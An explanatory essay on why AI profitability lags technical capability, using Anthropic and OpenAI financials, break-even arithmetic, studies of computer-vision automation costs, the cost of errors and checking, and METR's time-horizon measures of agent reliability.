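# Why profitability lags technical capability in AI, and how to tell a neglected method from an early one

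## The gap between a method that works and a method that pays

Profits in artificial intelligence tend to arrive well after the technical results that make them possible. A method's *technical capability* is what it can do at a stated quality, whatever it costs. Its profitability also depends on what the work is worth, what the system costs to set up and run, how many people adopt it, and who ends up with the money. This gap matters to anyone deciding where to put research funds, venture capital or a career. When a method works but hardly anyone invests in it, investors may have overlooked a good opportunity, or they may be staying away because they know it loses money on every job.

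In the spring of 2022, a contributor to an online forum asked why deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had not yet generated significant economic value. Deep learning had produced most of the famous AI results of the previous decade. The first to astonish the questioner was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and so many others followed that the questioner lost count. Capabilities that general, the questioner thought, must be convertible into enormous value. Building a company around new research takes time, but six years had passed and the questioner still saw no widely available self-driving cars, new kind of web search, or software that would summarise a paper or a law on demand.

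The question came with six possible explanations:

1. The research results do not carry over well to products, and need more research first.
2. The systems cost too much to run at a profit.
3. Turning an innovation into a popular, profitable product just takes a very long time.
4. Regulation gets in the way (the questioner left this one vague).
5. AI companies are holding back on purpose.
6. Models already run all through the economy, and the public does not notice.

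People who replied disagreed about most of these explanations, and some denied that there was any shortfall to explain. The explanations call for different responses. If the results don't carry over to products, the method doesn't yet do what buyers need, and the remedy is more research. If the method works but costs too much to run, an investor might reasonably wait for cheaper computing. If products are merely slow to build, the method could be worth backing today even though no one is making a profit from it yet. And if models are already in use everywhere, there is no missing value to look for.

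### Four dates in the life of a method

"It works" can mean any of four things: the method succeeds in a demonstration, it breaks even for some user, a large share of its potential users adopt it, or its seller makes a profit.

*Break-even* is the point at which a method's value to its user equals its full cost, which has three parts. *Fixed cost* is the one-time spending needed to build, adapt and install the system, however much it is used. *Running cost* is the cost of each further use, including computing and human checking. *Complementary investment* is the spending on data, training, software and reorganised work that a method needs before it pays. When a typical user could first break even, most such users will not have started using the method. The *adoption lag* is the time from that point to widespread use.

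These events were far apart for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. Language models were already impressing people when the forum question appeared. Anthropic first sold access to Claude in early 2023, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, and the figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The first-quarter row is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

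| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | loss of $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | loss of $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | loss of $8.06 billion |
| 2026, first quarter | about $4.7 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion |
| 2026, second quarter | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million |
| 2026, third quarter | $17 billion | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic made its first profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, more than three years after its first sale. It returned to a loss in the third quarter, which it attributes mainly to computing capacity bought at short notice and at high prices. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without those charges, the third quarter would show an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion,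 so even the date of a first profit depends on the accounting. A profitable quarter also recovers very little of the earlier losses. From the start of 2023 to September 2026, operating losses total nearly $13 billion, net of the one profitable quarter.

The net loss is an even worse guide to whether Claude pays. Anews gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it is a sign of the company's rising value: $94.3 billion reflects financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, that became more valuable as the company did.

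It is harder to find out when a user breaks even than when the seller first makes a profit, because no one reports the user's break-even to a regulator. Revenue growth as fast as Anthropic's suggests that many customers thought the product was worth the price, but the price may be lower than the full cost of providing it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was about $2.08. Some customers in 2025 may therefore have gained from Claude only because investors were covering part of the cost. The ratio can't prove this, since infrastructure spending would normally include training new models as well as serving customers.

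Wide use doesn't guarantee profit either. OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The *Financial Times* put that loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). Both loss figures come from press reports and they differ widely, but nobody disputes that OpenAI lost money.

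Some methods never get past the demonstration. AlphaGo is one, since hardly anybody needs to buy a Go champion. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a news item, reports that the laboratory lost $572 million in one year and more than $1 billion over three. These losses don't establish that DeepMind's main line of research, deep reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from a score), is a dead end. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the field, suggested that the missing payoff was a sign that it is, but the accounts cover the whole laboratory rather than one method, and Marcus himself allowed that the losses could be viewed as investment in research.

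### Why neglect looks suspicious

The efficient-market hypothesis is the theory that market prices already reflect all available information. Econlib's *quantum finance* (2014) retells a joke about it, in which one University of Chicago professor says he sees a $100 bill on the pavement and another says that's impossible, because someone would have picked it up already. In its weak, everyday form, the hypothesis means only that easy profits don't go unclaimed for long.

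The reasoning behind the weak form is simple. Suppose a method would reliably turn $1 million into $3 million within a year, and anyone competent could see this. Somebody would invest, and others would copy them. The competitors would bid up the pay of engineers who understand the method and undercut one another on the price of the result, until the return was no better than on other ventures of similar risk. If the chance to triple one's money is still there after five years, something in the description must be wrong. Perhaps the return is unreliable, the description leaves out some costs, or competent people cannot see the opportunity. The blog essay *Money On The Ground* (2014) compares such an opportunity to a banknote that has lain on a busy pavement for a long time, which is probably a picture of a banknote that somebody spray-painted there.

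This is why a claim that a method is neglected should arouse suspicion. Whoever makes it has to explain why all the people whose job is to look for such openings missed this one. They may not have thought about it, but that is a weak explanation if the method is famous.

The same reasoning also limits the suspicion. Markets become efficient because traders look for information, and they look, as Econlib points out, because they believe that markets are inefficient. If everyone agreed with the second professor, the bill would stay on the ground. Another Econlib essay on the joke adds that every successful innovation starts from an idea that nobody had thought of or managed to carry out. The weak form supports a presumption that is strong where many able people are looking and can act on what they find, and much weaker where only a few dozen specialists could recognise the opportunity. How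 strong it should be for AI is disputed, and was part of what the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about in 2021.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, separates three conditions. A price is *efficient* if it is neither too high nor too low relative to anything you could know; his example is Microsoft's share price. A market is *inexploitable* if its prices may well be wrong but you can't profit from the error. Houses in a city may be overpriced, for example, but there is no practical way to bet against them, and there are enough knowledgeable buyers that bargains are rare. A field is *adequate* if it contains no well-known, unused way of doing a great deal of good very cheaply. Adequacy extends the idea beyond markets, and the book's stated aim is to guess where society will be effective at pursuing a widely shared goal and where it won't. In an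 inexploitable field, a method can go unused for years even though no one has misjudged their own financial interests.

### Early, neglected or efficiently priced

A method is *early* if it works but would lose money if someone pursued it now at full cost. A method is *neglected* if it receives little investment even though, judging by what people can know today, investing now would be profitable. A field is *efficiently priced* if investment and prices already reflect the available evidence, so an informed outsider cannot expect to gain by disagreeing with them.

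Imagine three tools that process insurance claims. Each attracts $2 million of investment a year and saves an insurer $2 on every claim it handles.

The tool for motor claims is an early method because it costs $3 a claim in computing and human checking and loses money on each one. Selling more of it would increase the losses, so the only sensible spending is on reducing that cost.

The tool for household claims costs $1 a claim. There are 20 million such claims a year, so a seller who charged $1.50 would earn $10 million a year and recover the one-time $10 million cost of building and installing the system in about a year. If anyone who looked could establish these figures, $2 million a year is far too little, and the tool is neglected.

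The tool for marine claims also costs $1 per claim and sells at $1.50, but it handles only 5 million claims a year. It earns $2.5 million a year on the $2 million invested, which is a fair return for the risk. A bigger budget would not add to the number of claims it handles, because there are no more to be had, so this part of the market is efficiently priced.

All three tools have the same $2 million invested in them, so telling them apart requires knowing the cost per claim, the saving, the number of claims and the outlay. The labels can also overlap, because "early" describes a method and "efficiently priced" describes a field. The motor-claims tool could fit both if its backers know that it loses money and are spending only to cut its cost. That combination is probably the most common reason a method that works gets little money. Heavy investment doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI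 attracts enormous sums while making large losses, and whether its backers are right depends on its results in future years.

The definition of neglect depends on "what people can know now". To show that language models were neglected in 2022, one would have to show that a careful person, with the evidence then available on costs, reliability and demand, should have expected a return that justified the risk. A good outcome isn't enough, since a lottery ticket can win and still have been a poor purchase at its odds. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, so an investor who had backed it at the time of the forum question would have done extremely well, but that alone doesn't show that language models were neglected when the investment was made.

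### Whose benefit?

A method can pay for its users while losing money for its seller. If a tool saves a law firm $100 of labour on each contract, sells for $20 a contract, and costs its seller $25 to provide, the firm gains $80 and the seller loses $5, for a joint gain of $75. If the seller's cost falls to $5 and the price stays the same, the firm still gains $80, the seller makes $15, and the joint gain rises to $95. The seller's *captured share*, the fraction of a method's total benefit that its developer or seller keeps as profit, is then 15/95, or about 16%.

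The benefit to society is the joint gain plus any gains to everyone else, minus their losses. The $100 of labour counts in full only if the people who used to do the work find equally useful work. A client who gets a contract a week sooner adds to the total. A tool that only helps one trader outguess another can make its user a lot of money while adding almost nothing to the benefit to society.

A price cut can reduce what a model earns its seller without making the model less useful to customers. Nolan reports from Anthropic's amended prospectus that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its customers kept that money. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and presumably most of them get something out of it.

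A claim that a method is neglected should therefore say who is neglecting it. In the plain sense, a neglected method is one that would repay whoever funds it. A method that greatly benefits society but returns only a tiny share of that benefit to its funder would disappoint a venture fund, but it might still be an excellent use of a government's or a charity's budget. Such a method could fairly be called neglected by governments or charities, but it would be unfair to tell investors that they blundered by passing on it.

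Someone judging whether a method is neglected or early should first establish what it can do, and how well, on the actual task rather than in a demonstration. They should then ask whether its value to some identifiable user exceeds its full cost, including checking, installation and reorganising work. If it doesn't, the method is early, and the remaining questions are when costs will have fallen far enough and whether there is an *option value of waiting*, meaning a gain from delaying the investment until more is known or costs have fallen. If it does, they should ask why more people aren't already using the method and whether an ordinary adoption lag would explain that. The next question is who would keep the gain, because an investor who would capture none of it has good reason to stay away. The last questions are what the investors who have stayed away might know, what might be stopping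 them if they know nothing special, and whether prices already reflect the answer. If the case for the method survives these questions, it can reasonably be called neglected.

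## Working out whether a method pays on a given task

Finding out whether a method is still early for a given task takes only simple arithmetic. Over a year, what the method saves has to exceed what it costs:

*V* × (*s* − *c*) > *M* + *F* ÷ *L*

- *V* is the yearly volume: how many documents, claims or images the firm handles.
- *s* is the labour saved per item, in money.
- *c* is the running cost per item.
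- *M* is yearly maintenance, which the firm pays however much or little it uses the system.
- *F* is the fixed cost. Here it also covers one-time complementary investment, such as training staff.
- *L* is the number of years the system stays in use.

If *c* is larger than *s*, the method can't break even at any volume, as with the motor-claims tool in the previous section. If *s* is larger, the method breaks even at some volume, and it pays only if the firm has more work than that.

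Suppose a firm handles 40,000 documents a year and spends $4 of labour on each. An AI system saves 70% of that labour, or $2.80 a document, and costs $0.10 a document to run, so the firm saves $2.70 a document, or $108,000 a year. The system cost $300,000 to build and install, which is $100,000 a year over the three years the firm expects to use it. Maintenance adds $30,000 a year, bringing the total to $130,000. The firm therefore loses $22,000 a year, even though the system works.

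To break even, the firm would need about 48,150 documents a year ($130,000 divided by $2.70). Cheaper computing would hardly help, because even if computing were free, the firm would save $112,000 a year and still lose $18,000. Keeping the system longer would help more. Over four years, the fixed cost falls to $75,000 a year, and the loss becomes a profit of $3,000.

The $2.80 is a real saving only if the firm uses the freed time to get more work done or cut paid hours. If the system gives six clerks an extra hour a day and nobody's workload or hours change, the clerks have an easier day but the firm's wage bill stays the same.

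The formula leaves out discounting and the cost of errors. Discounting means counting later money as worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the firm would have to recover about $110,000 a year to repay its $300,000, which raises the loss to roughly $32,000. The cost of errors, covered in the next section, can matter more than everything in the formula.

### One supplier, many firms

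The firm in the example is too small for its own system, but it may not need its own. Suppose $240,000 of the fixed cost is for building the system and $60,000 is for adapting it to one firm's files and installing it there. Suppose also that $20,000 of the yearly maintenance keeps the system up to date and $10,000 supports one firm's installation. A supplier that sells to several identical firms pays the $240,000 once and the $20,000 once a year, however many firms it serves.

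| Firms served | Yearly saving after running cost | Yearly fixed cost and maintenance | Joint gain or loss | Documents each firm needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108,000 | $130,000 | −$22,000 | 48,150 |
| 2 | $216,000 | $160,000 | $56,000 | 29,630 |
| 10 | $1,080,000 | $400,000 | $680,000 | 14,810 |
| 100 | $10,800,000 | $3,100,000 | $7,700,000 | 11,480 |

A second customer turns the loss into a gain, and the price determines how the supplier and its customers split it. This is an economy of scale, because the average cost per item falls as the same system handles more items.

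The last column stops falling at about 11,110 documents because installing and maintaining the system still costs $30,000 a year for each firm. A firm with 10,000 documents saves only $27,000, so adding other customers won't make it worth serving unless somebody finds a cheaper way to install the system.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that spending of this kind will keep automation well behind technical progress. The "last mile" is the customisation that turns a general model into something a particular business can use.

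### Which vision tasks repay a system

Svanberg, Li and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the Brookings article, had already tried to do this sum for a whole economy in *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 working paper. It covered computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. Most earlier studies had measured "exposure", or whether AI could conceivably do a task. This one estimated whether a firm would save money by building a system to do it.

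The researchers went through O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and picked out by hand 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that software could do by analysing images, such as checking a tray for missing items. They then used an online survey platform to ask people familiar with each job how high a worker's error rate could get before the task would go to someone else, and got about nine answers per task. For the 33 tasks where they found nobody suitable, they used the average for the other tasks, which was 92% accuracy.

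They then estimated the cost of a system with the required accuracy. Engineering cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year afterwards. Data and computing costs were extra and depended on the accuracy. In the equation they used, halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much data. They assumed each system would last five years, discounted its costs at 5%, and compared the total with what the firm pays people to do the same task.

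The researchers give the example of a small bakery. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. For five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, that comes to about $14,000 of labor a year, and no camera system of this kind costs so little. The paper's engineering costs alone, spread over five years, are almost $600,000 a year. At $2,880 of checking per baker, it would take about 207 bakers to cover that, before paying for any data or computing. The researchers use the term *minimum viable scale* for the point where the system costs the same as the labor it would replace.

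Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses, and Svanberg and colleagues concluded that only 23% of that pay was worth automating if each firm had to build its own systems. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Thompson, one of the researchers, told Stackpole in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* that the systems cost too much to build and that there typically aren't enough workers doing any one task to justify the expense.

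The 23% changes less than one might expect under different assumptions. If a system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share would rise to 30%. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised it above 33%. Even in the researchers' "bare-bones" case, with free data, free computing and a two-engineer team, the share was only 49%. Some tasks occupy so few people in each firm that even a $1,000 system would lose money.

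Two of the inputs are weaker than these tests suggest. The engineering costs come from a single IBM project, which built a forecasting system rather than a vision system. The equation linking accuracy to data is based only on observations at or below 95% accuracy, yet about 40% of the tasks need more than that. For those tasks the researchers had to extrapolate, and costs rise fastest in that range.

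### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system either replaces the worker on a task entirely or not at all. The document system above saves 70% of the labour and leaves the rest to people, so their calculation doesn't cover it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, covers such partial automation by letting the firm choose how accurate a system to buy, with people finishing whatever the system leaves undone.

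That requires a way to convert accuracy into labour saved, and they took one from information theory. Suppose a worker has to sort photographs into eight equally common categories. Picking one category out of eight takes the equivalent of three yes-or-no decisions. If the software narrows the choice to two, the worker has one decision left, and the system has done two-thirds of the work. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to any number of categories, and lower the target where the job tolerates some errors. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is roughly the number of such decisions still to be made:

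share of labour saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty left by the AI) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job tolerates)

When the AI's remaining uncertainty is no more than the job tolerates, the share is 100% and the task is fully automated.

The conversion is based on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose as uncertainty grew. It is a strong assumption that the same holds in real work. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses may well look at the whole scan again anyway, in which case the software saves her very little time.

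To find out what accuracy costs, the team trained an image model under 80 different settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data, the size of the model and the length of training. Some of their results, for two sizes of system:

| Task | Labour saved, small system | Labour saved, medium system |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting into 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Sorting into 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

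The medium system used four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large, so its training took about 100 times the computation. On the two-category task, it saved a further 10.7% of the labour. A firm will pay for more accuracy only while the next improvement saves more in labour than it costs. For many tasks, improvements stop meeting that test before the system can do the whole job, so partial automation is cheapest even where full automation is possible.

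Li and colleagues applied this to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. They got the accuracy requirements from 3,778 members of an online survey panel who said they knew the job. They call these people "domain experts", which here means something like experienced workers. The language model GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers reviewed its answers.

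If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that goes to the visual part of these tasks (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). That 10.8% comes from a handful of very large employers, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing.

The share rises to 96.7% if one system serves all the firms in a narrowly defined industry, and to 99.6% if one system serves the whole US economy. Even then, the labour saved is less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

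The paper concludes that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. This fits the firm-level result but fits the economy-wide result poorly, because 95.8% of the pay in question then goes to tasks that are cheapest to automate completely. The results differ because the cost of accuracy is mostly fixed. A supplier pays once for the extra data and training, however many customers benefit, so a level of accuracy that would be far too expensive for one firm can be cheap when thousands share the cost. Partial automation then remains the best choice mainly for complicated tasks that few people do. The paper uses zoologists as an example because there aren't many of them and telling apart some 260 kinds of animal is hard for software.

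### Why 23% and 11% do not show a decline

The two headline numbers measure different things, and neither measures how conditions changed. They therefore don't show that automating vision work became half as attractive between 2024 and 2026.

Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to do a task. A system that replaced them entirely would cost $90,000 a year, and one that saved 70% of their time would cost $30,000. Svanberg and colleagues would count the whole $100,000 as worth automating, because full replacement costs less than paying people. Li and colleagues would count only the $70,000 of labour that the partial system saves, which is 30% less, because that system saves the firm more money overall.

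The change of definition can also have the opposite effect. If full replacement cost $150,000, Svanberg and colleagues would count nothing, while Li and colleagues would still count $70,000. So we can't attribute the whole gap to the change of definition without knowing how many tasks of each kind there are. The methods also differ in several other ways, most of which would lower the newer figure.

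| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm can choose | Full replacement or nothing | Any level of accuracy |
| What counts as automated | All the pay for a task worth replacing | Only the labour saved, within the visual part of the task |
| Accuracy the system must match | The worst a worker could get away with | What workers typically achieve |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
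| Where the workers are | Each occupation concentrated in some firms | Each occupation spread evenly over an industry's firms |
| Worth automating, firm by firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| Worth automating, one system for the economy | 88% | 99.6% |

Matching typical workers is harder than matching the worst acceptable ones, and retraining every two months costs more than retraining every year. Spreading an occupation's workers evenly across firms leaves each firm with fewer people on the same task, and so less to save. We can't know how much each of these factors matters without rerunning the models.

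Li and colleagues used survey answers from 2023, engineering costs from the same IBM project, adjusted for wage growth, and the same price of $0.34 for an hour of computing. The two studies therefore also don't provide separate measurements of prices two years apart.

Both studies agree that most vision tasks aren't worth automating for one firm at a time, but that most would be if firms could share a system. Asking individual firms whether a method pays can therefore mislead anyone judging whether it is neglected. A thousand firms can each be right to turn the method down even though a supplier serving all of them would make money.

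The 88% and 99.6% still overestimate what a supplier would find profitable. Both calculations add up the wages across firms and subtract the cost of building and running one system, but they leave out the cost of selling to each customer and installing the system there. Leaving out that cost in the document example would mean setting the $30,000 a year per firm to zero, and every firm would then be worth serving, however few documents it had.

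Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles. A system that reads X-rays for broken bones may not be able to read ultrasounds for cancer, even though O\*NET lists both under one task. Salespeople have to win customers one at a time, and in business software they may close as few as one deal in five. The images needed for training often belong to firms that have good reasons not to share them. *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (Svanberg, 2023), an earlier version of the work, identified data as the main cost of developing a system. This gives companies that already do the task and can record themselves doing it an advantage over outside suppliers, which may have the scale but lack the images.

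### From images to language

Both studies take their numbers only from computer vision, while nearly all the commercial interest is now in general-purpose language models such as Claude and ChatGPT. The researchers think the lessons carry over. Brookings describes computer vision as similar enough to language models to have similar economic effects, and Li and colleagues expect the same logic to hold wherever extra accuracy gets steadily more expensive. This is an argument by analogy, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

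The weakest part is the firm-level estimate. Both teams assume that a firm starts with a general image model and pays a team of engineers to specialise it. A firm that uses a language model can often skip that step and pay for each use, because the developer has already paid for training and spreads that fixed cost over all its customers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell their models this way.

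Suppose the document firm replaced its custom system with a general model that costs $0.50 a document to run, five times as much as before. Setup costs $30,000, again spread over three years, and maintenance costs $10,000 a year. If the model saves the same 70% of labour, the firm saves $2.30 per document after the running cost and breaks even at about 8,700 documents a year. At 40,000 documents it gains $72,000 a year, whereas the custom system lost $22,000 a year. The 11% and 23% figures would be the wrong starting point for this firm.

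Running cost needs more attention with language models than with vision systems, where it is so small that Li and colleagues could safely overestimate it. A language model that reads a long file and works through it in several steps might cost $3 a document, more than the $2.80 of labour it saves, and would then lose money at any volume. The price a provider charges may also be lower than its full cost, as Anthropic's may have been in late 2025.

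The case for a last mile in language is stronger, though partly out of date. Svanberg and colleagues argued in 2024 that firms would still have to fine-tune language models (train them further on their own material) to add things like product details. Their example was a manufacturer that wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs, when no general model would have been trained on those parts. Today a firm can often supply that information with each request. This removes much of the fixed cost but adds to the running cost, because the model has to process the information every time. The firm still has to organize the information, connect the model to its other software and decide who signs off the result.

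Svanberg and colleagues also pointed out that language models seem to transfer between settings much better than image models do, and that firms often already have large stores of text, while photographs have to be taken. Both differences would make more tasks worth automating. How many more depends on what fraction of language tasks a general model can handle without specialisation, which they left for future work.

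The method for measuring labour savings is the hardest to apply to other tasks. Li and colleagues' formula needs a list of possible answers to narrow down, so it suits sorting letters by subject or checking whether a contract contains a particular clause, but not drafting the contract. A draft that is 90% right may save most of a lawyer's time or none of it, depending on how long she takes to find the other 10%. Even on the simple document task, two minutes of checking by someone who earns $30 an hour adds $1 a document, twice what the model costs.

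## How errors and checking decide the value of a system

The break-even formula in the previous section left out the cost of errors. When a system gets some items wrong, somebody has to look for the errors and redo the ones they find, and the firm bears the loss from the ones they miss. The expected cost of an item, meaning the average over many items, is

*r* + *k* + *e* × [*d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

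- *r* is the cost of running the AI on one item.
- *k* is the cost of checking one item.
- *e* is the AI's error rate.
- *d* is the share of errors that the checker catches.
- *h* is the cost of redoing an item by hand.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

Suppose a person processes a document for $4 and an AI system does it for $0.10. We'll assume for now that the person never makes a mistake. Having a checker review each AI result costs $1 and catches 90% of the errors, and a person then redoes those documents for $4 each. Each missed error costs the firm $500, perhaps because the firm pays the wrong supplier.

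| AI accuracy | AI and checking | Redoing errors | Missed errors | Total per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.10 | $0.36 | $5.00 | $6.46 |
| 95% | $1.10 | $0.18 | $2.50 | $3.78 |
| 99% | $1.10 | $0.04 | $0.50 | $1.64 |
| 99.9% | $1.10 | less than $0.01 | $0.05 | $1.15 |

At 90% accuracy, the missed errors alone cost more than paying a person to do all the work. Out of 100 documents, the AI gets ten wrong and the checker catches nine of those. The one the checker misses costs $500, which averages $5 per document.

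The cost falls in a straight line as the error rate falls, but the firm saves nothing until the AI route costs less than $4 a document, because until then it can keep paying people. The AI route reaches that cost at about 94.6% accuracy. An improvement from 90% to 94% is worth nothing to this firm, while an improvement from 95% to 99% raises its saving from $0.22 to $2.36 a document. An outsider who watched the method improve for years without finding a buyer might think the market had overlooked it, when it wasn't yet accurate enough to save a buyer money.

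The accuracy needed to break even rises with the loss from each missed error. If a missed error costs only $100, the AI route breaks even at about 79% accuracy, and at 90% it costs $2.46 and is already profitable. The same system can therefore be early for paying invoices but profitable for sorting the post. Li and colleagues found for vision that extra accuracy gets steadily more expensive to build, so the firm that sorts post may never want the more accurate version.

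A second jump comes at about 99.8% accuracy, when skipping the check becomes cheaper than doing it. At 99%, skipping it would raise the cost from $1.64 to $5.10, but at 99.9% it would lower the cost from $1.15 to $0.60. The firm would have to check thousands of documents to be confident that the system had reached that level.

### People make mistakes too

This example is unfair to the AI because it assumes the worker makes no errors. Suppose a person gets 1% of documents wrong and nobody checks them. Using the person then costs $4 plus 1% of $500, or $9, and even the AI with 90% accuracy is cheaper at $6.46.

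That comparison is unfair to the person, because only the AI has a checker. If the same checker reviews the person's work, the human route costs about $5.54, which is less than the AI route at 90% accuracy but more than the AI route at 95%. The two routes now cost the same when the AI is about 92% accurate. At that accuracy, the AI makes eight mistakes for every one the person makes, but its much lower running cost offsets the cost of the extra mistakes.

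A fair comparison is therefore between two whole processes, each with the right amount of checking for it. It also requires knowing how often people get the task wrong, which many firms have never measured.

### Why tasks that are cheap to check pay first

Suppose an automatic test that costs $0.01 and catches 99% of errors replaces the checker. At 90% accuracy, with $500 lost on each missed error, the AI route costs $1.01 instead of $6.46. Break-even falls from about 95% accuracy to about 57%. Some programming is close to this, since a programmer can run a suite of tests on new code for almost nothing, but the tests can only catch errors in the behavior they cover.

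At the other extreme, checking can take as long as doing the work. If the checker's time in the example cost $4 per document, a checked AI system would lose money no matter how accurate it was.

Tasks that are inexpensive to check also tend to improve faster. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the scoring, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*). So accuracy often improves soonest on the tasks that need the least of it to be profitable.

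METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently tried models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks come from METR, whose own staff judged the designs, and they are only a small sample of work that is hard to check.

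### Errors over many steps

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running calculations and editing a document. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failed step ruins the result, the chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Raising the success rate of each step by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, raises that chance to about 95%, which cuts failures from about four in ten tasks to about one in twenty.

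This calculation counts every slip as final, which makes it misleading for many tasks. When a program won't run, for example, an agent can read the error message and fix the code. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five slips before they do harm, its effective failure rate drops from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%, even though it slips just as often. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

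The calculation can also be too optimistic, because errors may not be independent. An agent that misreads the instructions at step one may carry out the other 49 steps perfectly and deliver the wrong result.

One success on a long task doesn't show how often a system fails. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in model fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues objected in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that Google hadn't said how many tries it took or clearly defined what counted as human help. If nine similar runs had failed first, the operating system would have cost more than $9,000 in model fees, plus the time of the people who restarted the runs.

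### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

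In the 2025 paper, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that it may have doubled every four months in 2024. METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

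The 50% and 80% success rates used to define horizons have no special commercial meaning. With a human checker and $500 losses, the document firm needs about 95% accuracy, so work at the 80% horizon would still lose money. With the automatic test, it needs 57%. If the example's costs applied to work of any length, an agent with this test would cost $4.59 a document at its 50% horizon and lose money, but $1.90 at its 80% horizon and make money. The length of task worth delegating can therefore be far below the published horizon, and it depends on the buyer's cost of checking as much as on the model.

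It is also hard to tell from a longer horizon how much more useful a system has become. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as 30-minute tasks, and beyond that difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

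The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software tasks with a clear right answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for tidy problems. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that its AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record for judging a trend, but the data cover work that somebody needed done, so they are more relevant to a buyer than another benchmark result.

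### Agents on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that customers might pay for, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files, then three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

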